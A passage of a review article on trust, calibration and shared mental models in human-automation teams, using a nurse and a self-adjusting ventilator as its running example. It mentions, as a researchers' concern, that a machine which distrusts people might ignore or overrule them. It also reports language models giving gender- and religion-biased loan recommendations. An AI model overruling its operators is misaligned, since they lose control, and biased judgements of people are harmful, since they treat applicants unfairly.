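# Trust and understanding in human-automation teams

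## What a human-automation team is and what trust means in it

A human-automation team consists of at least one person and one automated system that depend on each other's work and serve a common goal. Such teams fly aircraft, run chemical plants, screen luggage at airports and, increasingly, do office work. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked how people in these teams decide when to rely on the machine. They have mostly treated that decision as a matter of trust.

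A nurse in an intensive care unit is looking after a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. A simple ventilator pushes air into the lungs at the rate and pressure a clinician sets. A self-adjusting ventilator measures the patient's breathing and changes the settings on its own. The nurse watches the patient, answers the alarms and can switch the machine back to manual. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) lists a similar simulated team, in which four people diagnose a patient and choose the treatment while an AI system suggests diagnoses and ventilates the patient automatically.

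The ventilator is automation, which means a machine or program doing something that a person did or could do. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review from which much of the field takes its vocabulary, defines automation in more detail as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Both definitions include a thermostat, an autopilot and an AI agent that drafts contracts. Some writers reserve the word "autonomy" for systems that learn and govern themselves, but the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. The nurse is the operator, the person who works with the automation, supervises it or acts on its advice.

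### Teammate or tool

People have long disagreed about whether the ventilator is a member of the team or only part of its equipment. Psychologists usually define a team as members who share a goal, have distinct roles and depend on each other's work. By that definition, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee with military operations in mind, does not count a soldier's rifle, helmet and map as teammates, even though the soldier relies heavily on them. Nor does it count several people as a team if they each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back. The committee would count an AI system as a teammate only if the system and the other members depend on each other and it has some freedom to act without instructions.

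The committee described at length the objections of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who would drop the word "teammate" altogether. He thinks it promises more than designers can deliver and leaves users misled and disappointed. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it clear who is in control. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, similarly argues in *Communications of the ACM* that calling AI a partner treats it as human, when only its answers matter. The committee granted that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of a good teammate, but it kept the word, partly as a standard to build towards. It also pointed out that armed forces have long worked with dogs and birds, and that nobody who calls a search dog part of the team thinks the dog is the handler's equal.

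*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) develops the animal comparison into a proposal to give each military AI system a human handler, who would take part in its repair and retraining and answer for its mistakes. On this view, AI systems are not agents, or at least not yet, but handlers should regard them as if they were. That last step is uncomfortable because handlers would be adopting a belief in order to improve their conduct, and it may not do so.

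Emma Wiles, a business professor at Boston University, had managers check identical work labeled as coming from either an "AI employee" or a chatbot. They caught 18% fewer errors when they believed an "AI employee" had produced it, according to *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026), from ISPR, a society for research on people's responses to technology. The magazine SUCCESS reported that 31% of the 1,261 personnel and finance managers in her survey said they already present AI as a teammate. Wiles's result supports Shneiderman's worry that such a title changes how carefully people check, though it doesn't settle whether a machine deserves the title.

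Researchers use the word "team" for very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams", published up to April 2025, which covered tasks as varied as checking faces at a door with a facial-recognition aid, playing a football video game with cars, and aerial reconnaissance. Across the 54 studies in those papers, the human managed in 20 and advised in four, while the AI managed in two and advised in 32. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) summarises the same review as showing that nearly half of this literature is about an assistant that waits for the user to start. A finding about "AI teammates" may well be a finding about decision aids, and so may not apply to a machine that acts continuously, as the ventilator does.

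One definition that Hughes and Habli quote requires a team to have mutual communication, a mutual sharing of intents, trust, and shared mental models (a mental model is an internal picture of how something works, used to predict what it will do). By that definition the nurse and the ventilator would not be a team, because the ventilator shares no intents and has no model of the nurse beyond the buttons she presses. The looser test of interdependence is more useful here. The nurse cannot adjust the airflow breath by breath for twelve hours, and the ventilator cannot detect that the patient has turned grey, so they depend on each other and she has to decide how far to trust it.

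### What the operator judges

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, whether human or machine, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable to it. A nurse would not need to trust a ventilator if she knew exactly what it would do, or if its behavior had no consequences for her goals.

In their account, she relies on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does, such as how reliably this ventilator has kept patients' oxygen where it should be. Process is how the automation does it, including whether its rules for changing the pressure make sense and suit the patient. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. A ventilator designed for adults may be the wrong machine for an infant even if it has a perfect record and sensible rules.

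Operators also use one kind of information to infer another. A nurse who has watched the ventilator for a month will form some idea of its rules, and a nurse who knows the rules can guess how it will perform with a new patient. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several kinds of information and fragile when it rests on only one. For example, someone who knows only that the ventilator has worked so far has no other reason to trust it the first time it does something odd.

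Lee and See took much of this structure from research on trust between people. The central source in that research is *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, in which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) describe trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...", whether or not the first party can monitor or control the second. They argue that people decide whether to trust someone by judging that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a good analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

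Mayer and colleagues give the example of a junior employee choosing a mentor. A mentor who knows the company well and is honest with everyone may still have no particular attachment to this employee, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. A well-meaning mentor could wreck the employee's career by not knowing who in the firm should hear what. Mayer and colleagues also insist that predictability is not enough for trust, because nobody trusts a boss with bad news if he predictably punishes whoever brings it.

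Lee and See pair ability with performance, integrity with process and benevolence with purpose. The first pair fits well, but the last is strained because Mayer and colleagues wrote their definition for a party whom the truster perceives to act "with volition", and a ventilator has no volition. Lee and See acknowledge that automation lacks intentions, but write that it embodies those of its designers, so the operator can ask about those instead. This is a reasonable repair, but a mentor's benevolence is directed at one employee, while a designer's purpose is directed at a class of patients and users whom the designer has never met. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, likewise find that benevolence is the part of the Mayer model that transfers least cleanly to machines. People still credit machines with motives, and Lee and See expected them to do so more as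 machines acquired speech and other human traits.

Trust in machines may also develop in a different order from trust between people. Between people, especially in close relationships, trust is thought to begin with predictability and reach faith only late. In a 1996 experiment that Lee and See discuss, Muir and Moray found that faith in automation mattered early and predictability later. Their operators had read a description of the automation's purpose, so they were in roughly the same position as a nurse who has attended the manufacturer's training day.

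### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness, trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Trustworthiness is how far the ventilator deserves trust for a given task. Trust is the nurse's attitude, and reliance is what she does, whether she leaves the automatic mode on or takes over. Lee and See connect them with a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They therefore call trust an attitude, whereas Mayer and colleagues call it a willingness. If trust were defined as an intention or an act, researchers could not distinguish its effects from those of workload or of the operator's confidence in her own skill.

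Circumstances often keep people from relying on automation they trust. Suppose the automatic mode is excellent, and the nurse knows it and means to use it. The patient suddenly gets worse, and setting up the mode would take three minutes she doesn't have, so she ventilates by hand. She does not rely on the machine, even though it is trustworthy and she trusts it. Conversely, a nurse who thinks little of the automatic mode may leave it running on an understaffed night because she has four other patients. Mayer and colleagues describe the same thing among people, who will cooperate with someone they distrust when they have no alternative.

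Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Over-trust exceeds the machine's capability and under-trust falls short of it. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If the ventilator chooses well 99% of the time for ordinary patients and 80% of the time for those with severe asthma, a nurse who expects 97% and 95% greatly underestimates the difference. Her over-trust with the asthmatic patients puts them at risk. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, a nurse's trust might apply to the oxygen control rather than the whole machine, or to the machine's performance tonight, when a sensor has been drifting, rather than over the past year.

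Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the resulting errors their standard names. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See illustrate it with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift aground after the navigation system malfunctioned. Disuse is neglect or under-use, and their example is paper mills where operators rejected the automatic controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term abuse for when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest.

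False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of real emergencies and goes off wrongly in only 1% of normal checks, and one check in a thousand is a real emergency. In 100,000 checks, the alarm will sound for 99 real emergencies and 999 false ones. A nurse who has learned to ignore it is responding to about ten false alarms for every true one, even though the detector is good.

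Over-trust tends to lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse, but misuse can have other causes. A nurse on an understaffed night shift may rely on a ventilator when she should not, even if she does not trust it too much. Another nurse on the shift would help her, but better training about the ventilator's limits would not.

### Measuring trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it. Most often they use questionnaires in which operators rate how dependable or competent the system is. They also watch behaviour, such as how often people accept the machine's advice or switch it off, and a smaller number of studies use physiological signals. Kohn and colleagues compared these methods and found that many measure something related to trust rather than trust itself. Some questionnaires cover the machine's trustworthiness, and behavioural measures record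 reliance. Kohn and colleagues also complain that newcomers to the field often make up their own scales without validating them.

Questionnaires and behaviour can indicate different levels of trust. A rating at the end of a shift reduces hours of changing trust to one number. Behaviour is up to date, but it also reflects workload, self-confidence and the lack of other options. In research by Dzindolet and colleagues from 2002, which Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, but were then more likely to leave the automated aid unused. In a 1993 study, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of its failures and the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people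 may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they offer this as a guess that needs testing. An experiment that records only what operators did therefore doesn't show what they thought of the machine.

All of these instruments measure a person's trust in a machine, such as a nurse's trust in a ventilator, and none measures the reverse. Lee and See (2004) observe that two people are each aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, and that how one person thinks the other sees them affects what they do. They found no such symmetry between people and machines. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, has since proposed that a machine could build its own model of how far to trust its user. How far machines now do this is partly an empirical question. Where they do not, the larger question is how a team is affected when only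 one member judges the other.

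## Why trust mostly runs from the operator to the machine

Suppose the nurse in the intensive care unit is working with a simple ventilator and a respiratory therapist who sets it by hand. She judges whether he understands the equipment, whether he really checked what he says he checked, and whether he cares how her patient does. He judges her too, because he needs her to call him quickly when the patient gets worse and otherwise leave his settings alone. Each can suffer from the other's mistakes, since a wrong pressure harms her patient and a late call makes his settings look bad. Each also knows that the other is watching. If he notices her rechecking his settings, he may explain them or take offence, and she will learn something about him either way.

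When the nurse's partner is a self-adjusting ventilator instead of a therapist, she still judges it and depends on what it does, but it has no estimate of her, so it accepts a setting from a careful nurse and a careless one alike. A bad setting will make it perform badly, but the harm falls on the patient, the nurse and the hospital. It also doesn't detect when she starts rechecking its settings, so it can't respond by explaining them. Lee and See noted this asymmetry. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) add in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* that people find it difficult to trust something that cannot itself trust, or feel guilt or betrayal as a person would.

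Mistaken trust is therefore harder to correct when it is placed in a machine than in a person. If the nurse trusts the therapist too little, he has a reason to change her mind and several ways to do it. If she relies on him with infants and he has only treated adults, he can tell her so. The ventilator will display a warning about infants only if a designer foresaw the problem. Otherwise the nurse has to notice her own mistake, with whatever help her training gives her.

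The ventilator has no estimate of how trustworthy the nurse is, although a person's trustworthiness towards a machine can change. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had 54 people play a computer game in which they and a virtual robot moved boxes out of a house. Heavy boxes needed both of them, while a player could carry a medium box alone but moved thirty times more slowly. Everyone played twice, and for half the players the robot failed during the second game. Its failures made those players trust and like it less, and also made them less trustworthy partners to it. An earlier experiment by Salem and colleagues, in which a robot asked people to do tasks instead of working alongside them, had suggested no such effect, so the effect may depend on real collaboration. The players were mostly under 30 and had little to lose in the game. Still, if operators do become less helpful after a machine fails,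 a machine with no estimate of its operator will keep relying on help that may not come.

### How trust in people and in machines starts and changes

Madhavan and Wiegmann reviewed research on both kinds of trust in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007). Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, cite that review for the view that people apply similar social rules to intelligent machines and to other people, and evaluate them in similar ways. Researchers disagree more about how much people trust a machine at first and how much a mistake damages that trust.

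One explanation is that people expect too much of machines. According to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, people commonly assume that a machine is perfect if they have not yet seen it work and know nothing else about its abilities. They first base their trust on the machine's purpose, which they assume is good, and begin to base it on performance too only after they have watched the machine work. This fits Muir and Moray's finding that faith in automation mattered early. The paper gives the example of ChatGPT users who trusted its answers at once and later discovered that some of its references did not exist.

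Researchers call this assumption the perfect automation schema. It implies that a machine's first error will damage trust more than a human colleague's would, because nobody expects a colleague to be perfect. Centeio Jorge and colleagues report research in which people with high expectations lost trust more steeply after an automation failure than after a human error. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes work that split the schema into two weakly related beliefs: a high expectation of how well automation will perform, and the belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. Only the all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after an error. A nurse who expects a ventilator to be right 99 times in 100 can presumably keep trusting it after one error, while a nurse who thinks one odd reading means the machine is broken will switch it off.

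In a rival account, which Rieger, Manzey and colleagues define in *Imperfect Automation Schema*, people trust AI advisers less than human ones from the start and throughout. Trust in both falls after a failure and slowly recovers in the same way as the adviser gets things right. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, designed an online experiment to disentangle the conflicting findings. Participants did a simulated medical X-ray task with an adviser that the researchers presented as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Separating the expert from the novice is sensible because part of the disagreement may come from the choice of human, since a machine could look perfect compared with a stranger but second-rate compared with a radiologist.

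Workload and perceived risk also affect how much people trust a machine relative to a human. Pearson et al. (2016) asked 126 people to choose the safest route for a military convoy when an automated tool and a human adviser disagreed. Trust in the tool fell as workload rose, and trust in the human rose as people perceived more risk. Perhaps people in danger prefer an adviser who could also suffer from bad advice, but the experiment didn't test this.

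### What it would mean for a machine to trust a person

Whether trust is one-way depends on what "the ventilator trusts the nurse" means. It could mean that the ventilator estimates how reliable she is, for example by recording that she usually answers an alarm within forty seconds. It could also mean that the ventilator acts on such an estimate, perhaps by sounding the alarm earlier when a slower nurse is on duty, or that it has something to lose if she fails.

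A machine's caution towards its users need not depend on what it has recorded or estimated about them. A ventilator could record users' response times and never use them. It could also make every user confirm a dangerous setting, which is cautious but requires no estimate of any individual user.

In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, a paper that came out of three research workshops, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) use the term "artificial trust" for trust by an artificial entity. Their example is an internal variable that the machine updates with evidence about someone's trustworthiness and that influences what the machine does. This requires no feelings. They acknowledge that the term is controversial. Some researchers hold that only humans can trust, and prefer "expectation" or "reliability" for a machine's estimates. Other people worry that machines will classify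 them as untrustworthy. Tielman and colleagues keep the word for mechanisms inspired by human trust, and accept that those mechanisms may work differently.

Mayer and colleagues put willingness to be vulnerable at the core of trust, and by their definition artificial trust is not trust. A designer can program a score that drops when the team fails, but a lower score hurts the machine only if the machine has interests, and none of the models discussed below includes that assumption. In this sense, trust runs only from the operator to the machine in all of these systems. In the other two senses, whether it also runs the other way depends on the machine. The ventilator has no estimate of the nurse, but some cars use a camera to check whether the driver is watching the road, and warn her if she isn't. Such a car estimates the driver's attention at that moment and acts on the result, but the estimate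 doesn't cover her driving skill.

### A model that works in both directions

The strongest case against calling trust one-way comes from work on robots. In 2021, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues published a model that uses the same equation for a person's trust in a robot and a robot's trust in a person. Tielman and colleagues credit them with the term "artificial trust."

The model describes a task by the capabilities it requires, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent who might do the task, whether human or robot, has some level of each capability, but the other party doesn't know those levels. It has only a belief, which is a probability distribution over the levels the agent might have. Trust is the probability that the agent will succeed, averaged over that belief:

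trust = ∫ P(success | λ, r) × belief(λ) dλ

Here r stands for the levels the task requires and λ for the levels the agent might have. When a robot does the judging, the model simplifies. It treats success as certain if the agent meets every requirement and impossible otherwise. It also takes each capability to be equally likely to lie anywhere between a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u. Trust for a single capability is then 1 if the requirement r is at or below ℓ, 0 if r is at or above u, and in between:

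(u − r) / (u − ℓ)

The robot multiplies the results for all the capabilities to get its trust in the agent for the whole task.

A ventilator could use this model to decide whether to leave a difficult adjustment to the nurse, based on her skill and her free attention. At the start the ventilator has no information about her, so the range for each capability runs from 0 to 1. She succeeds at a task that needs 0.4 of skill and 0.2 of attention, which raises the lower limits to those values. She then fails at a task that needs 0.8 of skill and 0.7 of attention, which reduces the upper limits to those values. The next task needs 0.5 of skill and 0.6 of attention. Trust in her skill is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.4), or 0.75, and trust in her attention is (0.7 − 0.6) / (0.7 − 0.2), or 0.2. The product is 0.15, so the task would be better left to somebody else.

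The failure in this example lowered both upper limits, although the nurse may have failed only because another patient needed her. In that case, the ventilator lowered its estimate of her skill because she was short of time, which is a weakness of the model. More observations would help to separate skill from available time, and the model has an alternative method that fits the limits to a long record of successes and failures. Neither method directly accounts for a nurse having less attention to spare at five in the morning than at midnight.

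Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested the model on 284 people recruited online. Participants watched short videos of a simulated self-driving car succeeding or failing at three driving tasks, and rated how far they trusted it to do a fourth. The model's predictions of their trust were off by 0.196 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 and 0.280 for two earlier models. This is a real improvement in predicting people's trust in a machine. The researchers tested a machine's trust in people only in simulations, with invented tasks and an invented agent whose abilities never changed. The estimates grew more accurate as observations accumulated, which is expected when the simulated agent behaves roughly as the model assumes. The work shows that a machine can compute an estimate of how far to trust a person, but it doesn't establish how accurate that estimate would be for real people.

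### What a machine can observe about a person

In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) looked for signs that an artificial teammate could use to judge whether a real person could and would do a task. The machine has to infer ability, benevolence and integrity from the person's behaviour because it cannot observe them directly.

In one experiment, 54 people spent ten minutes fetching products in a simulated supermarket for two artificial agents, X and Z. The researchers told one group that X was a friend. They told another that it was their last day at work and they needed to earn as much as possible, which gave them a motive to cheat. A third group had an easier task because they could see all the products from a distance, and a fourth played the ordinary version. The software recorded how quickly people worked, how often they helped X rather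 than Z, how often they lied and how often they gave up.

Few people lied or gave up, so the integrity part of the experiment failed. People's ratings of their own trustworthiness correlated at about 0.5 with the share of X's requests they completed. The correlation of 0.8 between favouring X and completing X's requests means little because the two measures overlap by definition.

The participants' own strategies seemed to matter more than any of this. When the researchers asked about their goals and allowed several answers, 39 of the 54 said they had tried to collect as many products as possible, and about half had gone for the easiest ones. Only two said they were helping X in particular. A machine that took a refusal as a sign of ill will would often have been wrong, because the product was on the far side of the shop.

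Centeio Jorge and colleagues also had no true measure of trustworthiness to compare their signs with, only people's reports about themselves. Without such a measure, artificial trust is harder to check than the nurse's trust in the ventilator. A hospital can compare her trust with records of how well the machine kept patients' oxygen in range, but it has no such records of a nurse's benevolence. Tielman and colleagues suggest that the aim should usually be better teamwork rather than a perfect model of the person, so researchers could test whether a team does better when the machine uses its estimate.

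They give a simple case in which a machine should "distrust" a person. The machine needs help and can ask either of two people, one busy and far away and the other idle and close by. It makes sense to distrust the busy one for this task, and nobody has reason to feel insulted. They are more careful about morally sensitive situations, where they would rather have machines trust people slightly too much than too little, partly because they fear that a machine that distrusts people will ignore or overrule them when it shouldn't.

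### Language models as judges of people

Language models can also judge people from descriptions alone. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, gave five models from OpenAI and Google descriptions of people who varied in competence, benevolence, integrity, age, gender and religion. The models had to rate a manager, set the size of a loan or donation, or decide how many days to travel with a guide or how long to leave children with a babysitter. The researchers ran 43,200 simulations and put the same scenarios to 1,000 people.

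The models responded to the same qualities as people, but more strongly. When the description presented a manager as competent rather than incompetent, the models' ratings rose by 3.58 points on average and people's by 1.57. People who thought someone was competent also tended to think they were kind and honest, while the models kept the three qualities more separate. The models therefore fit the theory of Mayer and colleagues better than people do, perhaps because they map words in a description to a judgement very consistently.

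The models also showed stronger and more consistent biases than the human participants. Most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman, and between $2,000 and $14,000 more to a Jewish applicant. The models differed a good deal from one another and newer ones have since replaced them, so these amounts may not hold for current systems. But a machine's estimate of a person could still draw on factors unrelated to their reliability.

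In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo and Churina (2026) studied how three small open models represent trustworthiness. They found that the models' internal activity differed between texts that people did and did not consider trustworthy, and that a simple linear classifier could detect the difference. The signal was most closely associated with fairness, certainty and taking responsibility.

A language model therefore has much of what it would need to judge its own user, but neither study shows that it does. Lerman and Dover's models judged strangers in invented scenarios, and Yeo and Churina studied reviews and similar texts. To establish artificial trust in an operator, researchers would have to show that a model forms an estimate of the person it is working with, revises it as they work together, and treats that person differently as a result. And if a bank used such a model to set loans, the bank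 rather than the model would lose the money when a borrower defaulted.

### Trust in human and AI teammates

If people respond to a machine's lack of trust in them, they should trust an AI teammate less than a human one in the same role. Georganta and Ulfert tested this in two experiments, mostly with students. Teams designed a fitness app by text chat, and each member had information that the others needed. The researchers introduced the software developer as an AI in some teams and as a human in the others. A person played the developer in every team and was trained to write the way people would expect an AI to write.

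In the first experiment, with 247 two-member teams, designers rated cognitive trust, which rests on competence and reliability, slightly lower for a partner they thought was an AI (3.95 out of 5) than for one they thought was human (4.25). Affective trust, which rests on emotional closeness, did not differ significantly. Designers who thought their partner was an AI also identified less with the team, though the teams performed about equally well.

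The second experiment had 106 teams of three, with two people in ordinary human roles and a developer who was supposedly either an AI or a human. This time the researchers found no significant differences. The gap in cognitive trust almost vanished, at 3.93 for the AI and 3.95 for the human. The gap in affective trust was wider than in the first experiment, at 3.21 against 3.44, but with fewer teams it could have been chance. This is decent evidence that people judged the AI equally competent, and weaker evidence that they felt equally close to it. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that a person alone with an AI may find it harder to feel part of one group with it.

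Both experiments test the effect of the label "AI" rather than of a machine. The person playing the AI could take offence, make an effort, wonder what the designer thought of him and judge the designer in return, none of which a ventilator can do. In the two-member teams, developers playing an AI trusted their partners less than developers playing a human did, with average scores of 3.57 and 3.85. Trust ran in both directions in these "human–AI teams" because both members were human. If real machines are worse than people at noticing and repairing a loss of trust, experiments of this kind will underestimate the difference.

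### How trust in a machine spreads through a team

A nurse will probably form an opinion of a new ventilator before she has used it, based on what her colleagues say. Tielman and colleagues describe reputation, meaning what others say about an agent's behaviour, as especially important when somebody has no direct experience of the agent. Secondhand trust saves time, but it can make evidence look stronger than it is. If four nurses recommend the ventilator but three of them are repeating what the fourth told them, the newcomer may think she is relying on four nurses' experience when she is relying on one's. Repetition can exaggerate a bad report in the same way, and if the bad reputation is undeserved, the ventilator, unlike a human therapist, depends on somebody else to defend it.

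People may also trust a machine because they trust those who built or introduced it. Tielman and colleagues ask whether employees who trust their manager will trust an AI system the manager introduces, and how much the developer's reputation matters. They consider the developer's influence understudied. These influences also complicate measurement, since a nurse who gives a ventilator a low rating may really be rating the hospital's management.

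Georganta and Ulfert's three-member teams offer some indirect evidence about how far teammates come to agree. Team membership accounted for 17% to 29% of the variation in how much people trusted their individual teammates, and for 11% of the variation in trust in the team as a whole, though the 11% could have been chance. The researchers found no sign that having an "AI" in the team affected how much the two other members trusted each other. These were strangers who exchanged text messages for less than an hour, so they had much less opportunity to influence one another than nurses who share a ward and its equipment for years.

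## What the operator and the machine understand of each other

People who have worked together for years know how their colleagues work as well as whom to trust. A nurse can tell from the way the respiratory therapist answers the phone that he has three other patients waiting, so she saves her routine question for later. He expects her to have cleared the patient's airway before calling him, because she always does. If he asks for "the usual settings" and she looks puzzled, he gives her the numbers. They need some picture of each other to predict what the other will do, notice when the other is overloaded, choose when to interrupt and clear up misunderstandings before they cause harm.

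A nurse who works with a ventilator may misunderstand the machine, and the machine may have no model of the nurse. Solving one of these problems can make the other worse.

### Common ground and shared mental models

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) begins with two anaesthetists during a brain operation. While the senior one was away checking on another case, the patient's heart slowed, and his junior treated it and paged him. The treatment overshot, so the heart was beating too fast by the time the senior anaesthetist came back. He glanced at the monitors and remarked on the fast heartbeat, and his junior replied that it was better than a slow one. That brief exchange was enough for them to start looking for the cause of the slow heartbeat.

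They could be this brief because of their common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and count on each other to share. It includes what they knew before they started, such as the hospital's procedures and each other's habits, as well as what has happened since and how things stand now. Klein and colleagues say people have to keep testing and repairing it, and they call the usually unspoken agreement to do so the Basic Compact. In one of their examples, Bob follows Alice's car home from a party because he doesn't know the way. If somebody else arranged this and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed to it, he may see her turn down side streets, decide she is lost and give up, while she circles back to look for him.

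Common ground also gives silence a meaning. If the therapist always speaks up when he sees the oxygen falling, the nurse can take his silence as a sign that it is steady.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides a shared mental model into a model of the task, which covers goals and procedures, and a model of the team, which covers roles and expectations. The nurse and the therapist share a task model if both expect to lower the oxygen before the pressure, and a team model if both expect the nurse to watch the patient while the therapist changes the settings. People with shared models can coordinate with less talking, which helps most in an emergency.

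Teams that include an AI seem to develop poorer shared understanding than all-human teams. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) reviews a simulated emergency-response task in which all-human teams had better shared mental models than mixed teams, and mixed teams performed worst of all. In a drone-operating task, mixed teams volunteered less information than all-human teams and asked for less. In another study it reviews, participants complained about communicating with the AI, but a person was playing the AI, as in Georganta and Ulfert's experiments. Schmutz and colleagues found no study that measured how much shared mental models affected human-AI teams' performance. The evidence up to 2024 therefore shows poor shared understanding alongside poor results, but it doesn't establish that one caused the other.

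### What automation lacks as a teammate

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out what a machine would need to work with people as they work with each other. It would have to enter into a Basic Compact, which includes warning its partners when it is about to fail. It would need an adequate model of their intentions and difficulties, and each would have to be able to predict the other. People would have to be able to redirect the machine. It would have to make its own status and intentions obvious, and interpret the signals people give about theirs. It would have to negotiate goals when the situation changed, and plan with people instead of presenting them with a finished plan. It would also have to help direct everyone's attention to what matters, and limit the time and effort spent on coordination.

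They thought no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter the kind of compact people make. At best, a future machine might take part like a young child or a novice, interpreting words too literally and missing nuance.

Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014) made a similar comparison for nuclear control rooms in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*. They drew seven principles from research on human teams and compared them with the limits other researchers had found in automation.

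| Principle of good human teams | Limits of human-automation teams in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Belief in the team | Appeals to team spirit do not change what automation does, and it has no sense of responsibility |
| Effective communication | Automation exchanges information only in set formats and interrupts clumsily |
| Leadership | Automation is indifferent to good leadership and unlikely to raise a crew's morale |
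| Monitoring and feedback | People and automation have trouble anticipating each other's intentions and actions |
| Coordination and assistance | Automation has limited ability to recognise when someone needs help or to adapt to situations its designers did not foresee |
| Awareness of what affects performance | Automation does not feel anxiety or time pressure as people do, and interacting with it can add to their workload |
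| Awareness that mental models differ and are hard to share | People and automation have difficulty forming a shared understanding of the situation |

Some of these differences are not disadvantages. A machine doesn't respond to appeals to team spirit, but it also doesn't slacken because others are working, as people in groups sometimes do. According to the last principle, people find shared understanding difficult too. Joe and colleagues describe how team members tend to assume that knowing what the system is doing means knowing what their colleagues are doing, so they sometimes fail to check each other's work.

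Automation can also weaken the understanding between the people on a team. Joe and colleagues describe a study in which Roth and O'Hara observed nuclear plant crews handling simulated disturbances with a new computerised system for emergency procedures. The system retrieved plant data, checked its quality, worked out the logic of each step and kept track of the crew's place in the procedure. This reduced the work so much that the supervisor could follow the procedure alone. The board operators, who work the controls, did little except carry out an occasional action when the supervisor asked. They told the researchers that they felt out of the loop, no longer knew how the procedure was going and were unsure what they should be doing. The old way of working had taken more effort but kept the whole crew informed. Neither the designers nor the plant's staff had expected the new system to change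 this.

Joe and colleagues wrote before modern language models, which have overcome some of these limits. An operator can now ask a machine a question in ordinary words and follow up on the answer. Schmutz and colleagues point out that by 2024 OpenAI's voice assistant could ask questions unprompted and hold a conversation that people could interrupt. Language models can also respond to situations they were not specifically programmed for, though not always correctly.

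Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) write in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that AI systems still lack the reputations, expected roles and accountability that help people interpret a colleague's mistakes. They also find that users still struggle to form accurate mental models of AI systems. Much of the automation in hospitals and power plants contains no language model, so its ability to communicate with operators is also still limited.

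### What the operator understands of the machine

A machine with several modes can respond differently to the same action. Suppose that in manual mode a ventilator holds the pressure a nurse sets, while in automatic mode it starts at her setting but soon changes it. If she sets the pressure thinking the ventilator is in manual mode when it is in automatic, she makes a mode error, which is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. She may then be surprised to find that the pressure has changed. Researchers use the term automation surprise for cases where a machine does something its operator did not expect.

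Klein and colleagues cite research in which airline pilots in highly automated cockpits were often baffled about what the flight management system was doing, why, and what it would do next. People commonly predict what a colleague will do by imagining what they themselves would do in the same situation, but this rarely works with a machine.

Automation may also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the automation can correct for the uneven lift, and the crew may notice nothing until it is close to the limit of what it can correct. They then take over late and unprepared, and the aircraft may swing well off course or out of its normal attitude during the handover. A human co-pilot who had to push harder and harder on the controls would probably mention it, so a co-pilot's silence is much better evidence than the automation's that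 nothing is wrong.

The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues object that such an alarm usually sounds either too early, and therefore too often, or too late. A good colleague would consider how quickly things were getting worse and what else the crew had to deal with.

Even an accurate mental model can go out of date. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team less accurate. Suppose a ventilator chooses the right settings for all 80 ordinary patients on a ward and the wrong ones for all 20 with severe asthma. The nurse has learned this, so she leaves the ordinary patients to the machine and chooses the settings for the others herself. She gets 18 right, so the team is right for 98 patients, compared with 80 for the machine alone.

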